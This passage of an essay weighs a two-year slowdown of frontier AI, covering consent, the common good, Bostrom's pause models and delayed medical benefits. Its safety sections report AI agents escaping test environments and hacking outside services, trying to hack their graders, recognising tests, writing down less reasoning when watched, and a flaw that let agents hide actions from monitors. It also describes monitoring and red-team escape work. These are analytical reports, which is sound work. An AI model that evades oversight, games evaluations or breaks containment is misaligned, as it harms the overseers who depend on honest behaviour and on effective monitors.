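If force makes the difference, it matters whether the slowdown is voluntary. Companies that agree to slow down resemble the scientist who retires, while a government that compels them is more like the gunman. But the comparison leaves out the danger to other people. If the operation had a one-in-five chance of blowing up the hospital, someone who stopped the surgeon would be protecting everyone else in the building, and the patient could hardly claim a right to treatment that endangered them. The first reader acknowledged that the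 case for speed depends largely on the risk being low, so deciding whether the law wrongs the patients requires estimating the risk first.

Opponents of slowing often use a more vivid example. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* asks whether someone should tell a man with advanced cancer that an international committee has banned his treatment. But a slowdown would leave existing treatments available and postpone ones that do not exist yet. Since nobody can say whether those would have reached him in time, he has a weaker complaint than the example suggests, though still a real one.

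Some opponents also argue that supporters of a pause bear the burden of proof, because governments usually allow a technology without first requiring proof that it is safe. One opponent imagines a leader whose advisers calculate that censoring a worthless professor would do slightly more good than harm. In this example, the leader should probably refuse, because such calculations tend to miss the effect on everyone else's freedom to speak. A critic replied that the leader should correct the estimate for this effect, rather than require the corrected benefits to exceed the harms by a large margin. On this view, a hunter who thinks a new gun is slightly more likely to injure him than to save him should put it down, even if he cannot say exactly what is wrong with it.

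Utilitarians do not need to settle the dispute about harm, because they count a death from a delayed cure as fully as a death from violence. They also count deaths in a catastrophe that no developer intended.

### Risking people's lives without asking them

Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of the technology industry, says that about six people are determining the future of eight billion without their consent. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) quotes his claim that the top AI executives see an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that everyone dies, and will take the bet. The claim is second-hand and he names no executives in the quotation, but the odds happen to match the test case. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road*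 (2026) adds that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but worried about the pressure of the race.

People impose small risks on one another every day without asking, for example by driving. The usual excuse is that the risk is small, nearly everyone benefits, and victims can claim compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that many people think the excuse requires compensation, and argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why society owes it. A 20% risk of extinction is not small, and extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Those who lose from a slowdown are in a somewhat better position, since governments could at least spend more on their care and on ordinary medical research.

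Requiring everyone's agreement would be unworkable, since any one person could veto a launch or a slowdown. Supporters of slowing AI argue that waiting keeps the choice open, because people can still launch AI next year but can't reverse extinction. That is true for humanity as a whole, but not for patients who die before then.

A utilitarian might ask instead what policy people would accept if they did not know whether they were young or old, healthy or sick. People in that position would probably choose the policy that gives the average person the best prospects, which again means adding up welfare. Critics answer that hypothetical consent does not count as actual consent, just as a neighbour may not take your car merely because you would have agreed to lend it.

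### A good that people can only share

The arguments so far all begin with what separate individuals gain or lose, but an older tradition begins with goods that people can only have together. A choir's performance is a simple example, because no singer has a separate share of it. Peace, fair courts and self-government are others. Aristotle thought that a city exists so that its citizens can live well, and that good governments aim at the common advantage. Thomas Aquinas brought this idea into Catholic thought.

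In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, Leo XIV (2026) starts from an earlier church council's definition of the common good as the social conditions that help people and groups reach fulfilment. He adds that it is "not the sum total of individual benefits", because such a sum leaves out what people create by acting together. He also writes that every individual matters and that grand political programmes are worthless unless people flourish, so he does not put the group above the person.

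Leo XIV's position partly supports slowing down. He defends slower adoption of AI because laws and institutions develop more slowly than the technology. He wants politics to be capable of "slowing things down when everything is accelerating", so that communities can still take part and ask questions. He also wants to "disarm" AI, meaning to free it from the race for commercial and geopolitical dominance. But he does not say how long a delay should last. He also counts algorithms and data among goods that belong to everyone, so a slowdown that left them with a few companies would satisfy only some of his demands.

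On this view, how people reach a slowdown matters as well as how much risk it removes. If a few companies privately agreed to the two-year slowdown in the test case, they might save many lives, but they would still be deciding for everyone else. The pope finds alignment insufficient for a similar reason. He fears that those who control AI will build their own morality into it, and he thinks making AI more moral is not enough if only a few people decide what is moral.

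A utilitarian can include much of this in the total. If self-government and trust make people's lives better, losing them counts as a harm. The total can also include what people achieve by cooperating. Utilitarians can even say, in principle, how many deaths would outweigh the benefits of a year of public debate. People in the common-good tradition would call that the wrong kind of question. They may be right, but a minister who has to choose when to end the slowdown still needs an answer.

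### Who may choose for everyone

Even if someone added up the welfare correctly, it would still be unclear who had the right to act on the result. Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, argued in September 2026 that companies should not decide on their own how much risk a society accepts from their products. In her view, governments owe their citizens a duty of care, and people would be less suspicious of a slowdown that governments called for than of one the industry designed.

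In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks the AI industry cannot restrain itself, and points out that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not to postpone selling Anthropic's shares to the public. He adds that bank supervisors are effective because the state can punish a bank. According to Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Anthropic warned in its filing that it might deploy models whose behaviour it could not adequately verify, and the company could still go public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's delay to its next model has some cost, but the company chose how long it would last.

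The same doubt applies to the people who would slow AI down. Dossier predicts that the employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter would also staff any committee that set the pace, because opponents of the idea would not want to join.

Public opinion in the United States appears to favour slowing. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters asked different questions, and someone who says AI is moving too fast has not necessarily agreed to wait two years for a cure. Americans are also only about 4% of the people at risk. The European movement Eumans similarly objects in Eunews that a handful of companies and two governments set the terms for everyone.

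In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the Yale political scientist Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, propose a more representative way to decide. They want a global citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Organisers of such assemblies usually choose members by lot, as courts choose juries, and give them time to hear evidence and deliberate.

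Landemore and Tang also think an assembly could help rivals trust one another. They compare the AI race to a group of hunters who can catch a stag if everyone stays at their post. Every hunter would rather have the stag than a hare, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will leave to catch a hare, and then the stag escapes. Companies and countries could likewise prefer a shared slowdown to a temporary lead and still race out of distrust. To stop racing, they need verification and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators cannot reassure a rival government if the companies hire them and set the thresholds they judge by.

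*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends using assemblies to judge what a society values and how much risk it will accept for it. Assemblies could also set limits in advance for officials who must act in an emergency, and later review whether those officials acted legitimately. They are less suited to diagnosing an urgent technical incident. Members could therefore say whether they would want to wait two years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, but they could not be expected to work out whether it would.

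An assembly also raises practical doubts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises researchers for concentrating on random selection and deliberation, and notes that these ideas have inspired AI companies to fund research on democracy. An assembly that depended on such money would lose the independence that Landemore and Tang consider essential. It would also need a way to make the US and Chinese governments listen. Setting one up takes time, but Kornbluh reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, warned in late 2026 of a meaningful risk of an AI takeover within six to twelve months.

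Utilitarians value legitimacy mainly for its effects. People are more likely to keep to a decision they consider fair, so a legitimate slowdown is more likely to last. Outsiders may also notice mistakes that developers have a financial reason to overlook. But a strict utilitarian would not treat an assembly's vote as final, since its members might gamble with the lives of children and future generations, who have no vote. A strict utilitarian also has reason to distrust a developer who acts alone on their own estimate, because if it is wrong, everyone else suffers the loss too.

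## Whether extra time makes AI safer

In the test case, a two-year slowdown cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, which means that safety research removes 13.4% of the remaining risk each year. Nobody has measured the real rate. McAleese guesses that the risk falls by one percentage point a year from a starting level of 50%, or about 2% of the risk each year. At that rate, two years would cut the risk from 20% to only 19.2%. On the total view, even this reduction would easily justify the wait if the agreement held. But for people now alive, the slowdown would do slightly more harm than good, because at the present death rate the risk would have to fall by about 1.1 points for them to break even.

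### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

In Bostrom's basic model, people now alive should wait longest to launch when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. If launching today would carry a 50% risk, the longest wait is 9.6 years, which comes when research removes about 8% of the remaining risk each year. The risk would by then have fallen to 22%. They should launch immediately if research removes only 1% a year, and wait only about a year if it removes 99%, by which time the risk would be 0.5%.

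A short wait can be best either because research has almost removed the danger or because research works so badly that waiting is pointless, so it doesn't show that the launch is safe. On the total view, however, slow research progress is usually a reason to wait longer, because deaths during the wait hardly matter compared with extinction.

### A pause once the system exists

In a more detailed model, Bostrom drops the simplifying assumption that safety research progresses at a constant rate. He assumes that it makes moderate progress before anyone can build superintelligence, because researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work later. Once the system exists, they can experiment on it in a closed environment, raise its abilities gradually and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". Progress then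 slows because researchers solve the easiest problems first.

The last column of the table assumes that the system is available now and that launching it today would carry a 20% risk.

| Stage | Length | Risk removed per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% | – |
| First burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
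| Moderate progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 8.1% or 6.2% |
| Slow progress | no limit | 2% | – |

Bostrom then looks for the best pause, assuming that people discount later years at 3%, are cautious and expect life after a launch to be twice as good. If the system is available now and the moderate stage cuts the risk by 5% a year, the best pause is 3.6 months when the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years when it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years when it starts at 80% or more. These lengths recur in his results because he assumes that research slows down at those points, so they are weak evidence of how long a real pause should last. It is a better supported conclusion that people should do much of their waiting just after the system exists, if research goes fastest then.

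Timing makes a large difference to the test case. Two years of extra research before the system exists would lower a 20% risk by 2.0 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on which of Bostrom's rates applies. Two years immediately after it exists would lower the risk by about 10 points. On these assumptions, the test case's figure of five points is too high for an early slowdown and too low for a late one.

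Bostrom also lets people choose how fast to develop the system. Suppose it would normally arrive in ten years, the risk is 20% today, and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. If people can't change the arrival date, they should pause for 3.6 months when the system arrives and launch at a risk of about 8.3%. If they could have the system today, they should take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at 10.5%. They would accept about two more percentage points of risk to launch nine years earlier.

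This reasoning underlies the first half of Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and depends on counting only people now alive. On the total view, two percentage points matter a great deal and nine years hardly at all, so people should not hurry towards superintelligence just to launch it earlier. Both views support the second half of the slogan, and the total view favours a much longer pause than Bostrom's.

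The idea of stopping at the last moment predates his model. Grace (2022) lists it in *Let's think about slowing down AI* among the reasons people had given her for not slowing AI. On this view, safety work is most useful just before dangerous AI arrives, so developers should get as close to it as possible and then stop. Grace thought many of the reasons on her list were at least somewhat wrong.

Developers may not be able to pause safely between building a superintelligence and launching it. In Bostrom's model, AI can cause a catastrophe only when people launch it. But in July, agents that were still inside OpenAI broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A finished superintelligence held back for more tests could do far more damage.

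This is a stronger objection to a long late pause than to a short one. The first burst of research removes about six percentage points of risk in less than four months, enough to justify a considerable chance that the system escapes. After 1.3 years, another year of research removes only about half a point, so if the system had a 1% yearly chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe, waiting longer would do more harm than good, even on the total view.

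Powerful AI systems could also make the world more dangerous before anyone launches superintelligence, for example by helping people make biological weapons. If the death rate doubled when such a system became available, the pause Bostrom finds best for a 20% starting risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months.

### Whether the useful stage has begun

Amodei has a similar reason for thinking a pause made little sense in 2023. He writes that trying to solve alignment with the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. In effect, he thinks something like Bostrom's windfall has started before anyone has built superintelligence.

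Amodei doesn't put a number on "greatly". If he means that two years would halve the risk, research would have to remove about 29% of the remaining risk each year, slightly more than the 25% that Bostrom assumes once the first burst is over. The risk would then fall from 20% to 10%, which is twice the reduction assumed in the test case.

The two men disagree mainly about how much researchers can learn from today's models that will still apply to much more capable ones. OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program that graded their work, and people fear similar cheating from more powerful systems. A training method that removes this fault now might also work on those systems. But a more capable model might hide the fault, or developers might build that model in a new way that makes the old methods useless. In that case, an early slowdown would gain little more than the 5% or 10% a year of Bostrom's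 first stage.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, may be a better use of the time gained by slowing down early. Amodei writes that AI is ahead of this research and advancing very quickly, although recent breakthroughs have convinced him that the research can succeed. If researchers need several years to build the tools, a slowdown that starts only once superintelligence exists could come too late.

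Bostrom also wants to save the pause for later because people who stop too early and gain nothing from it may be less willing to stop when it would help. But his plan has a similar weakness, since it relies on developers being willing to stop at the end. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company withdrew this promise in February.

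### What OpenAI gained from its pauses

OpenAI has recently tried slowing down for much shorter periods. After the July attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When the company announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned training run was still on hold, but smaller runs and tests continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the large run restarted on 28 August and that some smaller experiments were still on hold as of 1 September.

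OpenAI spent much of this time on security. It isolated programs from one another, restricted internet access and tested its defences against simulated attacks. It also extended a monitoring system that inspects a model's internal activity and sends suspicious cases to automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, employees are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. These safeguards limit the damage a misaligned model can do, but they don't improve its alignment.

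OpenAI also trained its models more heavily against dishonesty and cheating, and its published results look impressive. The company gave Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, very hard hacking tasks surrounded by decoy targets, to see whether the models would attack the decoys instead of doing the work. Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In another test, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol.

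But two weeks can't have produced most of this improvement. OpenAI credits several long-running alignment projects. According to Astra's safety documentation, OpenAI had also changed the data in the model's earliest stage of training, as well as the later grading. The comparison therefore shows that a newer model did better on these tests, but not how much the pause contributed.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services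 that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing.

This is better evidence that a short stop can help, because OpenAI found and closed security holes in a few days. But it had missed those holes during its security work in August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes.

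It is hard to tell from such discoveries how quickly extra time reduces risk. Each repair removes some danger, but finding so many flaws also suggests that the danger was greater than people had thought. A company could therefore become safer every month while its estimate of the remaining risk goes up.

The September work also suggests how AI might speed up safety research. Rodriguez reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If developers held frontier AI at its present level and gave those agents safety work, research could go much faster than it did a few years ago. More capable agents might make it faster still, which is an argument against stopping their development. But researchers would have to check the work, and misaligned agents might produce convincing work that is wrong. Looking for security holes in computer systems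 suits agents unusually well because people can easily confirm that a hole exists.

### When a model recognises the test

A fixed delay makes little sense if developers can find out how safe a system is before launching it. In another of his models, Bostrom assumes that nobody knows the system's risk at first. It is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its remaining risk.

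If the system exists today, the seven risks average 50%, and research cuts that to 40% by the first test. Passing the test lowers the estimate to about 24%, while failing raises it to 64%. Tests like these are fairly good at exposing a terrible system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

The best policy is then to launch soon after good test results and keep working after bad ones. In one version of Bostrom's model, the best wait averages 1.4 years for a system whose risk starts at 1% and 8.9 years for one whose risk starts at 99%. Testing can make the average launch later and safer, or earlier and riskier. In that version, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People gain from testing in both cases,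 though by less than 4%.

Bostrom adds that the benefit depends on how good the tests are and whether decision-makers act on the results. Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. If a dangerous system did the same and behaved well in those tests, it would fail half as often as Bostrom assumes, and passing the first test would lower the estimated risk from 40% to 34% instead of 24%. If it recognised every test, researchers would learn nothing from a pass. A failure would still be as bad a sign as before.

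Repeating the test may not help much either, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones. The same problem weakens OpenAI's finding that Astra never went for the decoys. Rodriguez says Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it, so researchers can't fully rely on its notes as a check. OpenAI released Astra even though the outside testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

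Developers can respond by monitoring models during real work and by inspecting their internal activity, as OpenAI now does. Interpretability might one day show when a model has recognised a test. These methods take time to develop, and more capable models will probably be better at recognising tests, so slowing frontier AI could help testers catch up. But if a two-year slowdown ended before they succeeded, developers would still have little idea whether a good test result meant that a model was safe or that it had recognised the test.

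### Progress that accumulates during a pause

A slowdown can also make AI more dangerous afterwards. If chips and algorithms keep improving while developers pause the training of frontier models, developers can use all of those improvements as soon as the pause ends. People in the field call this an overhang. Bostrom warns that AI might then advance explosively and be riskier than if it had improved steadily. In an extreme case, a pause could last until people are able to run dangerous models on ordinary home computers, which would make the models almost impossible to regulate.

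If better chips and algorithms together let developers train with four times as much effective computing power each year, the first model after a two-year pause could use 16 times as much as the last one before it. In the test case, this jump would cancel the benefit of the slowdown if it raised the risk of catastrophe by a third, from 15% back to 20%. For people now alive, at the present death rate, an increase of about a quarter would be enough to make the slowdown not worthwhile.

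The size of the jump would depend on the kind of slowdown. If governments cap the computing power used to train a model and raise the cap gradually, developers can't use everything they have stored up at once. Progressing at half speed for four years delays AI as much as a two-year pause, but without a sudden restart. A pause might also slow the improvements themselves, since researchers need computing power to try out new algorithms and companies have less reason to buy chips they can't use for training. The objection is strongest against a complete stop that ends on a fixed date with no limits afterwards.

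Grace mentions a stronger version of the argument, which holds that faster progress now makes later progress smoother, and that smooth progress matters more than extra time. On this view, developers should use new chips as soon as they are available so that no overhang builds up. But they would also reach dangerous levels of capability sooner, with less safety research done.

Slowing down might also give people less experience with weaker AI before they had to live with something much stronger. For example, developers learned about faults in AI agents from the July attack, which did little damage and hurt nobody. If they had stopped before building agents that could carry out such an attack, they might have discovered the same faults in a more dangerous model.

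This is a good argument against skipping several levels of capability at once, but a weak one against spending longer at each level, because people could keep using and studying existing models during a slowdown. For example, they could spend two more years gaining experience with agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

### What would measure the rate

No study has directly measured how much a year of research lowers the chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe can happen only once, so researchers would instead have to measure dangerous behaviour that might lead to one, such as agents attacking systems outside their task.

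OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol is a start, but the two models differ in both ability and safety training. A better experiment would make two versions of one partly trained model. Developers would finish one with the best safety methods of a year ago and the other with today's, keeping both equally capable. Outside testers would then give both versions the same realistic tasks, without telling the developers what the tasks were, and count how often each misbehaved. They would also need good evidence that neither version could recognise the tests.

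A second experiment could test whether a safety method developed on today's model still works when researchers apply it unchanged to the next, more capable one. If it removed nearly as much bad behaviour there, the result would strengthen Amodei's case for slowing down now, while a method that stopped working would strengthen Bostrom's case for saving the delay for later.

The experiments would have to be large. If the older version misbehaved in 20% of tasks, testers would need about 3,300 tasks per version to have a good chance of detecting a 13.4% fall in that rate, the yearly decline in the test case. If it misbehaved in only one task in 10,000, they would need about eight million per version. The rarest failures might matter most, because a single action that a model had never taken in a test could cause a catastrophe.

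## What people lose while AI is delayed

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year and 124 million over the two years of the test case. Bostrom uses the daily figure to show that doing without superintelligence is not safe either. At the present death rate, a day's delay could result in at most 170,000 avoidable deaths, and the real number is probably much lower.

Even Bostrom's own assumptions give a lower number. He supposes that after a successful launch, everyone would have the same yearly chance of dying as a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate, about 16,000 people would still die each day, mostly from causes such as accidents and violence, so the launch would prevent about 154,000 deaths a day. If the launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths prevented falls to 123,000 a day. This still assumes that every patient in the world gets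 the new treatments on launch day, and that nothing short of a more capable model could have saved them.

The figure counts only deaths, so it leaves out people who suffer pain, dementia or poverty for longer because help comes late. The daily number of deaths will also probably rise because the world's population is ageing.

Postponing a drug's discovery can postpone treatment by just as long, even when clinical trials are slow. Suppose AI would find a cancer drug in 2027 and testing takes ten years, so patients get it in 2037. If a slowdown postpones the discovery to 2029, patients get the drug in 2039. Two years' worth of patients still die because of the slowdown, but in 2037 and 2038 rather than in 2027 and 2028. If, however, hospitals can test 100 drugs a year and 300 are already waiting, finding the next 100 two years late delays nobody's treatment, unless the new drugs are promising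 enough to jump the queue. The harm from a slowdown therefore depends on which step limits how fast drugs reach patients.

### From a more capable model to a life saved

More capable models help most directly with discovery. An early step in developing many drugs is designing a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target in the body. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models did this with little human help, and more than 20% of their designs worked, though the rate ranged from zero to 90% across targets. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* puts the usual success rate at 10 to 15%, and reports that Claude reached 35% when it worked on one target at a time. Two outside companies helped test the designs in the laboratory.

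Twice as many working designs would save researchers a lot of time. But many of the targets were standard and had already been studied extensively, and turning a binder into a medicine takes years. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* also reports that Anthropic did not use its most capable model. Researchers could therefore do the same work during a slowdown.

A drug must then go through trials, and their length depends partly on how well it works. Suppose 20% of patients die without treatment. To have a good chance of detecting a fall to 18%, researchers need about 6,000 patients in each group, but they need only about 200 if the drug halves deaths to 10%. Covid-19 vaccines went from design to public use in less than a year, partly because they worked so well and so many people were catching the disease. If frontier AI finds much better drugs, it could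 shorten trials too.

But some effects take years to appear. Researchers may have to wait ten years to find out whether a drug prevents dementia over that period. A drug against ageing would take even longer to test, unless they found an early sign in the body that reliably predicted a longer life.

Companies also have to document their trials for regulators. In *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*, Buntz (2025) reports Anthropic's claim that the drug maker Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the documentation of a clinical study from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Buntz also writes that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and ten weeks is less than 2% of ten years. A company may save that time more than once per drug, but it can already do so with the models of 2025, and officials still have to review what it submits.

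Manufacturing medicines and getting them to patients depend even less on frontier AI. A year after the first Covid-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although doctors have been able to cure it with antibiotics since the mid-twentieth century. These patients need money, clinics and reliable supplies, and a two-year slowdown would probably do them little harm. It could do much more harm to people with Alzheimer's disease, because nobody knows how to stop the brain damage it causes and a more capable model might find a way.

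Superintelligence might speed up the later steps as well. It might predict a drug's effects well enough that regulators would accept much shorter trials, or design factories that are quick and cheap to build. The further AI gets beyond human ability, the less useful today's bottlenecks are for estimating what people would lose from a delay.

### Cures in five to ten years

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, between 2031 and 2036. At the United Nations in September 2026, he predicted "profound progress in the near future" on diseases that have plagued people for millennia (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). At the usual pace, a drug that enters development now would reach patients between 2036 and 2041. His forecast can therefore come true only if companies and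 regulators work much faster than they do today, or if many of the cures are already in development.

Amodei states the forecast as a belief at the start of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gives no calculation there, but he links to an earlier essay on the benefits of AI. He also runs a company that sells AI to drug makers. However, he is proposing a slowdown, and large, early benefits count against it.

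Others make more modest claims. Jonah Cool of Anthropic told Fortune (*Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, 2026) that he wants AI agents to take over the slow work of analysis and coordination so that people can make the discoveries. Bostrom argues for speed for the sake of people now alive, but he thinks AI just short of superintelligence is unlikely to reduce death rates quickly. Many new treatments would first have to pass long trials, then take more time to reach enough people around the world.

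Economists have a more general reason for doubt, called the weak-link argument. If a product needs several kinds of work and AI speeds up only some, the slowest remaining kind limits overall progress. For example, if discovery takes four years and everything else takes eight, instant discovery shortens the process by only a third. These doubts make the early end of Amodei's range look unlikely, but none of them includes an alternative date for the cures. Speeding up even a late cure can still be worthwhile, because each year gained saves another year's worth of patients.

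### What faster work has produced so far

Software is a good place to test the weak-link argument because programmers took up AI early and leave public records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared how much the two produced afterwards. The earlier date made it less likely that the comparison group was also using AI undetected.

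The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that complete whole tasks alone. Developers who adopted all of them wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 180% more changes and worked on 50% more projects, but finished only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found that more new apps appeared on four large app marketplaces from mid-2025, but total use of new apps did not rise.

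The gains shrink because people still have to review the code and prepare it for release. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when neither can replace the other and rises as they become easier to swap. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human work that follows. If the two mattered equally to begin with, doubling the AI's output without adding human work would raise final output by 21%, and unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%.

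Medicine may work similarly if AI proposes the drugs and people test them, though the numbers would differ. Even for software, the study is limited because it covers little of what companies write for their own use and measures quality only by ratings and downloads. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have been about to start a busy project anyway. As one check, the economists applied the same method to coding tools without AI.

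Companies report a similar gap between effort and results. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June. Eighty per cent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added to their organisation's profit. That share had hardly changed in a year, although the share of organisations expanding AI across the whole business had grown from 38% to 44%. Only about 6% credited AI with both a significant effect and at least 5% of their organisation's profit.

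These are people's impressions, and profit is a poor measure of what people would lose in a slowdown. If competition forces companies to pass their savings on to customers, profits stay flat while customers are better off, and a utilitarian counts that gain. Still, neither study shows growth near the 10% that Jones's planner expects from AI. His figure is for much more capable systems, so these results cannot refute it, but they are a reason not to assume that growth follows as soon as a model improves.

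### Who found the enzyme system

One AI search in biology was fast, but its result is uncertain. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unfamiliar system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system combines a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA) with a repeating stretch of DNA. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases. About 950 agents then searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 candidates, and further selection left the 20 most promising. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

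Nobody yet knows what the system does. Amodei said it might be a new way to edit genes, and shares in gene-editing companies fell. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's scientists put the repeating DNA into ordinary gut bacteria, which made small RNA molecules from it. The scientists have not shown that the supposed enzyme is active or that the system can edit anything, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. Aaron Engelhart, a University of Minnesota biologist who was not involved, called the results very interesting but preliminary.

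A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had been studying the same system for four years. The team had not published its findings but had shared key ones with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. The Irish Times reports that the company told reporters it does not train Claude on users' conversations and knew of no earlier publication on the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work. It adds that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the company's claim is about the pattern beside it.

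The dispute matters here because it is about how much time AI saved. If Claude worked independently, it found in about a day something that Mestre says his team had found more than a year earlier. If his unpublished work somehow guided it, Claude contributed less. Either way, scientists already had the finding and would presumably have published it eventually, and it is still a long way from any treatment. The case is decent evidence that AI can speed up searches, but we can learn almost nothing from it about when patients will benefit.

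### What existing models could do during a slowdown

A slowdown would not take any of these tools away. Rodriguez argues that people are far from making full use of the AI they already have, and that today's models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy. If she is right, much of the benefit would come just as soon even if frontier AI stopped improving for two years.

Some evidence supports this. Luebbert's *Agents in biology* describes a test in which AI agents had to collect genetic sequences from a public virus database. Even the strongest models were not reliable enough for research, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100% once her team gave them a purpose-built search tool. The McKinsey survey also supports this, since the few organisations that profit most from AI tend to have redesigned their work around it. A fifth of respondents also said the cost of running AI limited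 how much they used it. A cap on training might ease that constraint by freeing some chips to run existing models, provided companies did not respond by buying fewer chips.

Safety concerns also limit what existing models do for medicine. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it set the model to pass some biology and chemistry questions to an older one, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Such rules are meant to keep dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it, but they can also hinder honest researchers. If two years of work produced safeguards that could tell these researchers from malicious users, biologists would get more out of existing models.

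The main reply is that the largest gains need stronger systems, and the software study partly supports this. Autocomplete alone raised the number of releases by 10%, compared with 30% for the full set of tools. The effects also followed the launches of major new models. Programmers would probably not have reached 30% just by getting better at using autocomplete.

The reply is much stronger for anyone who expects AI to end ageing. In Bostrom's model, a successful launch gives the average person 1,400 more years of life instead of 40. Even if existing models could add 20 years to everyone's life, they would supply only about 1.5% of that gain, and a slowdown would delay the rest. Someone who mainly expects better drugs and quicker research can still believe that existing models would provide much of the benefit during a slowdown.

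### The test case with a quarter of the benefit delayed

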